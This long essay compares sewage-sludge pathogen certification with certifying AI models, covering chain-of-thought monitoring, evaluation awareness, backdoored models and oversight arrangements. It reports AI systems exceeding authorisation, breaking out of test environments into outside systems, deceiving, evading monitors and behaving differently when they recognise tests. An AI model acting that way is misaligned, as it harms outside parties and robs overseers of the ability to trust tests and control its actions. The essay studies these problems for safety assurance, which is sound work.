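Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Another program, usually a language model, can read this reasoning and flag signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a promising but imperfect opportunity. They warned that such monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, and that developers' choices in building models might make it impossible.

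There is good evidence that the method has worked. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it flags by the share of good runs it does not flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Scores tended to rise as models wrote longer reasoning, which makes sense because longer text gives the monitor more to examine.

A monitor with a high score can still leave people a lot of work. One that correctly classifies 90% of bad runs and 90% of good ones scores 0.81. If ten runs in 100,000 are bad, it flags nine of them along with about 10,000 good ones. Someone has to review all the flagged runs or let a second program decide which to ignore.

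In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that even the most advanced reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought, so they would have had trouble hiding anything from a reader. By November, however, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grew more intelligent.

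AISI reached a similar conclusion in December from its own pre-release testing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues expected. 凤凰网科技 describes the main results. Recent models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing out the steps, and they are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to. In simulated break-outs, they also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

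These results are limited, partly because the models were told to leave things out and AISI had no data on how often they do this in ordinary use. The models also struggled to keep doing it over very long stretches of reasoning. The break-out rates excluded runs in which a model refused to try, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

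A certifier should therefore give less weight to the absence of flags than it would have a year ago. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that the monitor never flags a model without one. If the monitor would flag 90% of faulty models, the absence of a flag cuts the chance of a fault to about 2%. If a newer model can evade the monitor half the time, the log would look the same, but the chance would fall only to 11%.

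The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which recommends developing standards for measuring how well chain of thought monitoring works and considering the results when developing and deploying models. For a certificate, this would mean retesting the monitor with every new model, as a careful operator recalibrates a thermometer. The tests would have to include cases in which a model is trying to hide something, since the certificate is about those cases.

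### Incident reports

An incident report describes harm or near-harm that has already happened, like the absences in Milwaukee. This evidence arrives late, but it comes from real use, and a single report can show that an earlier assurance was wrong.

AISI had to make such a report about its own work after AI agents with internet access, during a test of hacking skills, went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's response. AISI published the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. It then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its evaluations. Like EPA after Milwaukee, AISI changed the conditions of operation rather than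 only adding another test of the product.

The number of reported incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many go unnoticed. When AISI used a monitor to count attempts at cheating in its evaluations, it treated the total as a lower bound. It also checked the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, much as a laboratory adds a known number of eggs to a sample to measure recovery. If the monitor caught 60% of such examples, 12 detected attempts would suggest about 20 in total. But people find clumsy cheating more easily than subtle cheating, so a recovery rate based on their examples is probably too high for subtle cheating, which matters most.

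Monitors also have to run wherever agents do. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitoring. The first two claims are that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its agents internally, and that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. An unmonitored research server is like the cold corner of a compost heap, where pathogens can survive. A year without incident reports from that server is no evidence that its agents behaved well.

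### The missing temperature

None of these measures is backed by the kind of experiment that makes a compost log useful. Researchers exposed eggs and other organisms to different temperatures for different times and counted the survivors, and EPA based its formula on such work. An operator can therefore infer from the time and temperature on a chart that the eggs are dead. No developer can use a training log this way, because no known training condition removes the tendency to behave well in tests and harmfully outside them.

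Researchers could plant hidden faults in many models, apply different amounts and kinds of training, and count how many models kept their fault after each. The counting would be possible because they would know what triggers each fault. *Sleeper Agents* reports some early results of this kind, and they are discouraging.

Even a good curve for planted faults might not apply to faults that arise by accident. Heat can kill any roundworm egg because it damages proteins and membranes that every egg needs. Hidden faults in AI models may not share such a weakness, so a treatment that removed one could leave another untouched.

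Training a model against a monitor could simply teach it to avoid setting the monitor off. This is a risk if developers try to train for better oversight so that any remaining fault would at least be visible.

For now, a developer's records can show that the model, its tools and its safeguards are the same ones that were tested. This is worth checking continuously, because a new tool or further training can change how a model behaves. But an unchanged model still has any faults that the tests missed.

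## Checking whether the test changes what it measures

An AI model may recognise a safety test and behave differently, which a roundworm egg counted in a laboratory can't do. This is probably the most obvious objection to comparing AI safety tests with sanitation tests, but sanitation has had a milder version of the problem. Around 2001, engineers noticed that faecal coliforms that had apparently died in treatment were alive in the next machine.

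### Coliforms that came back

Many plants treat sludge by anaerobic digestion, in which microbes break it down in a sealed tank without oxygen. Mesophilic digesters run at around 35°C and thermophilic ones at 50°C or more. The plant then removes much of the water by spinning the sludge in a centrifuge or squeezing it in a belt filter press.

Laboratories count coliforms per gram of dry solids, so removing water shouldn't raise the count. But the Water Research Foundation's *Examination of Reactivation of Fecal Coliforms* describes a study of seven plants with centrifuges, four of which had higher counts immediately after dewatering, often by several orders of magnitude. Erkan's 2011 thesis, *Reactivation Potential of Indicator Bacteria*, reviews the research and gives typical increases of 10,000- to 100,000-fold after thermophilic digestion and up to tenfold after mesophilic digestion.

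A four-log rise in the coliform count after centrifuging can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose raw sludge has ten million coliforms per gram and digested sludge has 100. Digestion seems to have reduced coliforms by five log, and the sludge is well under the Class A limit of 1,000. If the count after the centrifuge is a million, the real reduction was only one log, and the sludge is a thousand times over the limit.

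Studies disagree about the cooler, mesophilic digesters. In four British plants that used mesophilic digestion and centrifuges, *E. coli* rose by 63, 74, 394 and 3,452%. The largest rise is about 1.6 log, but the two smallest are around 0.2 log, which could easily be ordinary variation between samples. Chen, Murthy and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of digestion and dewatering on sudden increases and regrowth*, sampled five thermophilic and five mesophilic digestion processes. With centrifuges, they typically saw an immediate rise after thermophilic digestion but none after mesophilic digestion. Counts also rose gradually during storage after both kinds of digestion if the plant used a centrifuge. They saw neither the immediate nor the gradual rise with belt presses.

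Ordinary growth is too slow to explain the immediate rise. *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes to double in good conditions, and a four-log increase needs just over 13 doublings, or about four and a half hours. Erkan reviews the other explanations that researchers have tested:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other bacteria (*Bacillus*) gave false positives | Add *Bacillus* to digested sludge | The coliform count didn't change |
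| The centrifuge was dirty | Disinfect it first | The count still rose |
| Spinning broke up clumps that had counted as one bacterium | Break up the sludge with a blender, ultrasound or an extruder | No significant rise |
| The removed water contained something that stopped growth | Put the water back | The count rose, but not in repeat experiments |
| The bacteria were alive but wouldn't grow in the laboratory | Count their DNA instead | The DNA count stayed high when the ordinary count fell |

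The last explanation has the most support. Standard methods count only bacteria that grow in the laboratory, whereas the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies and measures a chosen piece of DNA. Higgins and colleagues (2007), whose experiment Erkan describes, used both on sludge from a thermophilic plant. The two methods gave nearly the same number of *E. coli* in the sludge entering the digester, but PCR gave a far higher number in the sludge leaving it. The two numbers were close again after the sludge went through the centrifuge.

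PCR can also detect DNA from dead cells, so the gap between the DNA count and the growth-based count after digestion wouldn't be enough to show that the bacteria had survived. But dead cells can't start growing again, and the growth-based count rose to match the DNA count after the centrifuge. Higgins and colleagues concluded that the heat and other stresses of digestion had left the bacteria alive but unable to grow, and that dewatering had somehow reversed this.

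Nobody has shown exactly how a centrifuge does this. *Evaluation of Bacterial Pathogen and Indicator Densities After Dewatering* favours the same explanation but couldn't rule out contamination or growth inhibitors at every plant. It also found that, among the plants with a rebound, higher digestion temperatures were associated with larger rebounds. Some of the lowest coliform counts after digestion may therefore have been the most misleading.

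Coliform regrowth complicates the argument that a process harsh enough to kill worm eggs has very probably killed everything else. Yankey, Chen and Murthy note that coliforms can rebound even after digestion that brings them within the Class A limit, for which EPA sets times and temperatures. In their laboratory tests, no *E. coli* would grow after 16 hours of heat, but intact cells were still visible after 14 days. Intact cells may be dead, and the researchers say someone needs to test whether they can grow again. If they can, *E. coli* might outlast worm eggs, which are usually ranked as the hardiest organisms in the sludge.

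The rebound may matter less for health than for certification. In *Do alternate bacterial indicators and pathogens increase after centrifuge dewatering* (2011), Chen and colleagues generally found no sudden increase or regrowth of *Salmonella* after thermophilic digestion, even where coliforms had rebounded. *Salmonella* did regrow in storage after the one mesophilic process they tested. They judged the overall risk to the public minimal.

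Plants can avoid being misled by sampling the sludge after dewatering. The US limits apply to sludge when somebody uses or disposes of it, but Erkan reports that plants commonly sample right after digestion because they assume dewatering can only lower the count.

Digestion changed the coliforms' ability to grow in the laboratory much more than it changed whether they were alive, so a count that measured live bacteria well in raw sludge measured them poorly in digested sludge. This happened even though the coliforms were not responding to the laboratory. Training an AI model could similarly make a safety test less accurate.

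### Training until the test passes

Developers test a model repeatedly while building it. When a version fails a safety test, they can train it further and test it again, or choose another version. The version they release will usually be one that passed, but it may have passed partly because they made many attempts.

Suppose a developer tests 100 models, 20 of which have a hidden fault, and all 80 sound models and one faulty model pass. If the developer discards the 19 that fail, one of the remaining 81 is faulty, or 1.2%. Suppose instead that the developer retrains those 19 until they pass, and that in each round a failing model has a 10% chance of losing the fault and a 5% chance of keeping it but learning to pass. When all 19 have passed, about six of them are still faulty. Including the faulty model that passed at the start, about seven of the 100 models are faulty, although all 100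 pass the test.

In this example, a model that passed first time has a 1.2% chance of being faulty, while one that passed after retraining has a 33% chance. Both have the same final result, so the certifier also needs to know how many versions failed and how the developer responded. The 10% and 5% are invented, and nobody knows the real figures for the faults that matter most. *Sleeper Agents* shows that retraining can hide a fault without fixing it, since safety training sometimes made its models look safer but left the planted behaviour intact.

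Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studies selection over many generations of models. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", which are really just pairs of numbers. One number is how good the belief looks in a test and the other is how much good it does in use. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good and does harm. If both numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, and ρ is the correlation between them, then:

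share of beliefs that are deceptive = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

Half of all beliefs look good, so doubling this share gives the proportion of good-looking beliefs that do harm:

| Correlation between test and real value (ρ) | Deceptive share of all beliefs | Harmful share of those that look good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.8 would be very good for a safety benchmark, but a fifth of what looks good would still be harmful, even before any selection.

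Eicher then let the models reproduce, with higher-scoring ones more likely to have descendants. In the simplest version, test scores rose to nearly the same final level whatever the correlation, averaging about 0.39 to 0.43. The models' real value ranged from slightly below zero with no correlation to 0.40 with a perfect one. Somebody who saw only the scores couldn't have told whether the test measured anything useful.

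A later version starts with three groups of beliefs: good, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive group made up 10% of the pool, about 32% of the beliefs in the surviving models were deceptive. Some of this roughly threefold increase comes from the definitions. The neutral group sits close to zero on both numbers, so it probably includes many beliefs that look slightly good and do slight harm, and the 32% includes those too.

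Eicher found that deception fell significantly, without a loss in test scores, only when evaluators improved over time, the test changed, and new beliefs kept entering the population. The simulation shows how selection on a mediocre test can go wrong, but not how mediocre the real tests are. Real training changes each model directly in response to its score, rather than only choosing among existing models.

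### A rate that fell to zero

A large fall in a failure rate could come from real improvement, selection, or both. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described the following month. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did.

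Some of this improvement is very likely real, because a drop from 48% to zero is far too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size. It is harder to tell how far the improvement extends to other situations, because a developer that has just had a serious incident will naturally try to train the behaviour away, and a test based on the same incident may resemble that training.

OpenAI seems to have recognised the concern. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised it to explain which alignment tests it had built after training, and how one of them, a honeypot (a planted temptation), related to the training and to the incident. The revision adds that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

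Writing a test after a model has been trained is a good defence against selection, because training can't have fitted the model to questions that didn't exist yet. The defence is only partial if the developer already knew what kind of question to expect. It ends once the developer uses the results to decide how to train the next model. The test is then part of the selection process, and someone has to write a new one.

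A new test may still look like a test, however, and a model can recognise one it has never seen before.

### Recognising a test

Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Santos-Grueiro defines a model as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about whether it is being tested. An unusually tidy prompt or an implausible company name would be enough, even if inconclusive, as long as it is more common in tests than in use.

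The dependence can be incidental or strategic. A model might refuse harmful requests written in the style of the benchmarks it trained on, but not the same requests in another style, which is ordinary brittleness. Or it might behave well under test because this serves an aim it pursues differently elsewhere. The second case is much more worrying, but Santos-Grueiro points out that the two look the same during the test.

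To show that the problem can occur in a real model, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently on equivalent prompts without them. Standard training on examples was enough, and the examples contained no harmful content. As with other planted flaws, this result does not show how often ordinary training produces such a flaw.

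The damage to a test result depends heavily on how many runs the model recognises. Suppose that a faulty model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in use. Only the unrecognised runs then provide evidence. If a tester does 1,000 runs and sees no failures, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives these bounds at 95% confidence:

| Share of runs recognised | Runs that provide evidence | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
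|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 41.1% | 589 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |

If recognition is unrelated to the content of a run, a model that recognises the test in 41.1% of runs does little harm to the result, because the 411 wasted runs out of 1,000 are easy to replace. The result would become nearly worthless only if the model recognised the test in almost every run. In practice, though, the scenarios with the strongest temptations may also be the most contrived. The unrecognised runs could then be mostly the easy ones, and doing more runs wouldn't fix that.

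### How often models recognise tests

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news outlet Forkast. Apollo concluded, in a statement quoted by Transformer, that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

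In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card also describes more signs that the newer model knew it was being evaluated. If both findings are right, the same score is weaker evidence of alignment for the newer model than for the older one.

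Other companies' models do this too. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, cited Anthropic's own system card in reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. At one point the model wrote to its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that describe this behavior, and says it appears to increase with model size.

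These reports are hard to compare because they measure different things. Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites a finding that models that don't reason before answering mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of it. A model that stops mentioning tests may therefore still be just as good at recognising them.

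A tester can instead ask the model directly whether a transcript came from a test. In an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, nine leading models judged this for 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

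This measures how well a model can spot a test when asked. It doesn't show whether the model suspects a test without being asked, or acts on its suspicions. *EvalDetectBench* leaves that question aside because methods for measuring it are still at an early stage. It also found that scores under the earlier approach depended on which AI model had written the transcript, so some of the apparent ability to spot tests may have been an ability to recognize a particular model's writing. Scores also depended on how the tester worded the question, and the same wording didn't suit every model.

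### More realistic tests

The natural response is to make tests look more like real use. Replaying real conversations does this well for chat, because a real user wrote everything the model reads except the earlier replies. It works less well for agent tests, which models were best at recognising. A simulated office needs files, emails and colleagues that fit together, and a single inconsistency could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

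A safety test needs to be harder to pass than the situations it stands in for, which also makes it difficult to keep realistic. Real conversations seldom contain a strong temptation to do serious harm, so testers usually have to invent one, and invented scenarios are easier to recognise as tests. One compromise is to collect the hardest requests that real people have made. OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely than Sol to a set of challenging requests from real use and from human testers trying to break the model. The requests from real use should show few signs of being a test, but they cover only the kinds of trouble that users have already caused.

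### Signals inside the model

PCR settled much of the argument about coliforms because it detects bacteria whether or not they will grow. Researchers hope to do something similar for models by reading their activations instead of what they write.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested six openly available models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. The study trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. At the best layer of each model, the probe achieved an AUROC above 0.7, so the activations of all six models contained some information that distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

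An AUROC of 0.7 means the probe ranks three in ten pairs the wrong way round, which is too unreliable for sorting individual runs by whether the model recognised the test. Choosing the best layer may also inflate the score. Most importantly, test prompts and real prompts differ in style, so the probe could be detecting style rather than anything like a judgement that this is a test.

Researchers can check whether the signal matters by suppressing it in the activations and rerunning the test. If misbehaviour increases, the earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognition. They would also need to test random adjustments of the same size, because interfering with a network can make it behave badly for other reasons. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that a signal can be detectable inside a model without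 offering any way to change its behaviour.

Laboratories also calibrate PCR on samples with a known number of gene copies, which lets them convert a reading into a count. A probe for evaluation awareness has no such scale, and even a perfect one would detect only that the model recognized the test, not whether it had a hidden fault. A certifier would learn which test results to discount, but would still need other evidence about how the model behaves in use.

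### Whether recognition is a bad sign

The fact that a model recognises a test may be very little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A capable model that reads a contrived scenario carefully will often notice that it is contrived, for the same reason that it notices a mistake in a contract. If sound and faulty models both recognise 40% of their tests, learning that a particular model recognised a test does not change the odds that it is faulty.

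*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* supports this view. It treats a change in behaviour, a distinction in the model's internal activity, and a causal link between the two as separate things, any of which can occur without the others. For example, a model's internal activity can differ when a prompt looks like a test, while its answer stays the same.

Recognizing a test could even make a model look worse than it is. Models sometimes comply with a harmful request more readily when it seems hypothetical. A model that blackmails an executive in an obviously fictional scenario might not blackmail a real one, although relying on that would be rash.

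These are good reasons not to treat evaluation awareness as evidence of a fault, but they don't restore the value of a pass. Apollo's statement about Astra covered both alignment and misalignment because either kind of model might behave well in a test it recognises. To count the pass as evidence, a certifier has to show that recognising the test didn't change the model's behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* offers a way to measure this, called the safety validity gap. The tester writes two versions of a prompt with the same meaning, one of which looks more like a test, and compares some measure of safety S:

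gap = |S in the test-like version − S in the realistic version|

If a model refuses 96% of harmful requests in the test-like version and 91% in the realistic one, the gap is 0.05. The study also runs harmless prompts through the same procedure to check that the method doesn't create differences by itself. The gap for these prompts should be close to zero. A certificate should give both refusal rates because the formula ignores the direction of the gap, and a model that refuses less when a prompt looks real is a much bigger problem than one that refuses more.

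The realistic version is still a test. If the model recognises both versions as tests, it may behave well in both, and the gap will be zero even if it behaves badly in use. A small gap is reassuring only if the model mistook the realistic version for real use. The model's failure to mention a test isn't enough to show that it did.

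## Deciding what a partial pass allows

Certifiers often have good but incomplete evidence. Sanitation regulators have rules for this situation. Sludge that doesn't meet the Class A standard can still be spread on farmland, under restrictions that keep people and animals away while the remaining pathogens die.

### Waiting for the eggs to die

A producer can show that sludge is Class B by testing it or by using a recognised treatment. To pass the test in the Code of Federal Regulations, seven samples must have a geometric mean below two million faecal coliforms per gram, 2,000 times the Class A limit. A geometric mean gives a single high sample much less weight than an ordinary average does. If six samples contain one million per gram and the seventh contains 100 million, the geometric mean is about 1.9 million and the batch passes, although the ordinary average is about 15 million.

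EPA expects some pathogens to survive a Class B treatment, and it sets no Class B limit for worm eggs. A Class B result therefore supports no claim about eggs, and the rules for the land have to deal with them instead:

| What happens on the land | Minimum wait after spreading |
|---|---|
| Harvest of food, feed or fibre crops in general | 30 days |
| Grazing | 30 days |
| Public access, where exposure is unlikely | 30 days |
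| Public access, where exposure is likely | 1 year |
| Harvest of turf for lawns or busy public land | 1 year |
| Harvest of food crops that touch the soil but grow above it | 14 months |
| Harvest of root crops, if the sludge lay on the surface for at least four months before the farmer dug it in | 20 months |
| Harvest of root crops, if the farmer dug it in sooner | 38 months |

Root crops such as carrots have the longest waiting period because people eat the part that grew in contact with the sludge, and because soil protects worm eggs from the sunlight and drying that kill them on the surface. A farmer who leaves the sludge on the surface for four months can harvest carrots 18 months earlier than one who ploughs it in at once. Some eggs can outlast even the 38-month wait, since they can survive in soil for up to seven years.

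The rule for septage, the contents of septic tanks, also seems to account for eggs. If the operator adds enough lime to hold the pH at 12 for 30 minutes, the limits on grazing, turf and public access no longer apply, but all the waiting periods for crops still do. That fits the Ethiopian lime experiment, in which a short time at high pH killed most of the *E. coli* but left most of the eggs alive.

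These limits work only where someone can enforce them. A farmer can close a field for a year, but nobody can check what a gardener does with a bag of compost, which is a good reason to require bagged sludge to be Class A. Compost from worm toilets is just as hard to check, because it is usually in a household's own garden. Since Badekar and colleagues found live eggs in it, it is sensible to use it only on plants that nobody will eat, though the person who empties the toilet still has to handle the eggs.

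### Conditional and local approval

According to EPA, its Pathogen Equivalency Committee may attach conditions or restrictions to a new process when the applicant's data are substantial but not sufficient for full approval. A condition usually requires extra microbial monitoring at the full-scale plant for a set period, and may end once the new data are in. A restriction limits how people can use the land, much as for Class B. If the applicant has good results for optional organisms such as *Enterococcus*, the committee can set lighter terms or none.

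An approval can also be limited to one site, in which case the applicant tests one sludge at that location. National approval requires laboratory work on all the types of sludge that the process might treat, and a process that depends heavily on the local climate is unlikely to get it.

In either case, the laboratory work sets limits for every key variable, and the approval doesn't cover a plant that runs cooler or wetter than the tested range. The applicant also has to write an operating manual describing how the plant will run, and the committee won't finalise its recommendation without it.

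The committee has ten members from EPA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose expertise includes parasitology, medicine and wastewater engineering. It only makes recommendations, and the permitting authority, which is the state or federal office that licenses the plant, makes the decision. That office can refuse to recognise even a national recommendation.

Applicants have little freedom to choose an easy test. EPA sets the organisms and the log reductions. The committee disregards data the applicant collected before writing a test plan, so an applicant can't run trials until one goes well and then write the plan around it.

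### Who judges an AI model

In the United States, nobody acts as the permitting authority for AI models. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking skills. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch.

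A wider plan followed in September, when executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no legal duties. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The company runs controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

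Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December to each hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies' minimum internal standards for technical controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before there is a standard to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

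These auditors will examine a company's controls, which is closer to checking a compost plant's thermometers than to counting eggs. But experiments have shown compost operators what a given temperature does to the eggs, and the auditors have no equivalent experiments for a company's controls.

Embedded assessors get closer to the models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

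In November, METR published its first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely give its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that outsiders saw the evidence and roughly how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. Being able to check it matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

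OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Such arrangements have some value, though some critics think they are worse than useless. Without METR's November report, outsiders would know less about Anthropic and wouldn't know how much evidence it was withholding. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published in September, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it would assess, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the hardest to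 answer, since an inspector whom the plant can dismiss isn't a permitting authority.

### What the laws require

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a California law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies can verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

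A developer breaches SB 53 if, for example, it doesn't follow the safety framework it wrote and published. Failing a safety test is not in itself a breach. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, warns that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* identifies a further problem in New York's law, which also holds developers to frameworks they write themselves. A developer can comply more easily by promising less. Sludge producers would be similarly tempted to set low targets if they could choose their own log reductions.

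Legislators have proposed remedies. A July bill in the New York State Assembly (2026) would introduce third-party verifiers unaffiliated with the developer. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, are amending them to set standards for such assessments.

The companies also want their own standards body. In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation to vet the most powerful models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would be patterned on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to launch such a body by early 2027, without government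 oversight. The body would set standards for testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors.

A shared standard would stop each company from choosing its own, but the companies would still choose the shared one together. Hassabis also expects industry to provide most of the money to pay for expert staff and computing power. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

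| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who can publish | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company sets the controls and an auditor assesses them | Auditors report to the board; the accord has no stated public report | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within the access it has | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic decides |
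| Assessors at OpenAI | Assessors, within an agreed scope | Assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay | OpenAI decides |
| SB 53 | The developer, in its own framework | The developer must disclose its practices | The state can act if the developer breaks its own framework |
| Planned Standards Authority | The authority would set the standards | Not yet known | Not yet known |

A stock exchange has proposed another way to make safety findings public. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes rules that would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI safeguards, with public reporting.

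The proposals differ most in the last column of the table. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of them. Under a draft federal bill, attorneys general could ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or deter the deployment of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role.

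Better assessors would not make the tests any harder to pass. An independent laboratory that counted only coliforms would still miss parasite eggs. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the civil liberties group CDT, supports the case for outside assessors but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

### Graded release

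AI developers use restrictions similar to land limits. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone but restricts Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards, to approved organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

This is a sensible response to misuse because it keeps the most dangerous help away from most of the people who might want it. It protects much less against a fault in the model itself. Staff at an approved hospital laboratory don't want to cause harm, but a model with a hidden fault would work there with fewer safeguards and perhaps with access to more sensitive systems.

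A restriction on land use can end on a fixed date because worm eggs die in the soil. A model's faults don't fade with time, so a temporary restriction on a model is useful only if someone uses that time to gather evidence, as EPA expects under a conditional approval.

A developer can't enforce any limits on a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that define it. Anyone can then run the model without the safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Publishing the weights therefore calls for the strictest certificate, as with the bag of compost.

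Sometimes the evidence doesn't justify even a limited release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned launch. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and cited a Wall Street Journal report of more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. So a failed behaviour test can stop a launch, at least when the company chooses to act on it, as OpenAI did here under a standard it had set itself.

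Anyone certifying GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, would want to know what OpenAI changed after the earlier failure, in case retraining had only taught the model to pass the test.

### Harm before release

Limits on customers can't prevent harm that starts inside the company, including during testing. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

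Class B limits don't protect treatment plant workers either. These workers handle raw sludge long before anyone certifies it, so they rely on protective clothing and hygiene. Unlike sludge, an AI agent with a hidden fault could also interfere with the research that produces its successor.

A developer would therefore need to certify a model in stages, much as EPA approves a process only at the scale tested. The first certificate might cover tests in a sealed environment, the next might cover work by the company's own staff, and only a later one would cover use by customers. There is some movement in this direction. The White House accord calls for controls during training as well as deployment. SE Gyges quotes a pledge by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that embedded evaluators will help assess training pipelines as well as finished models.

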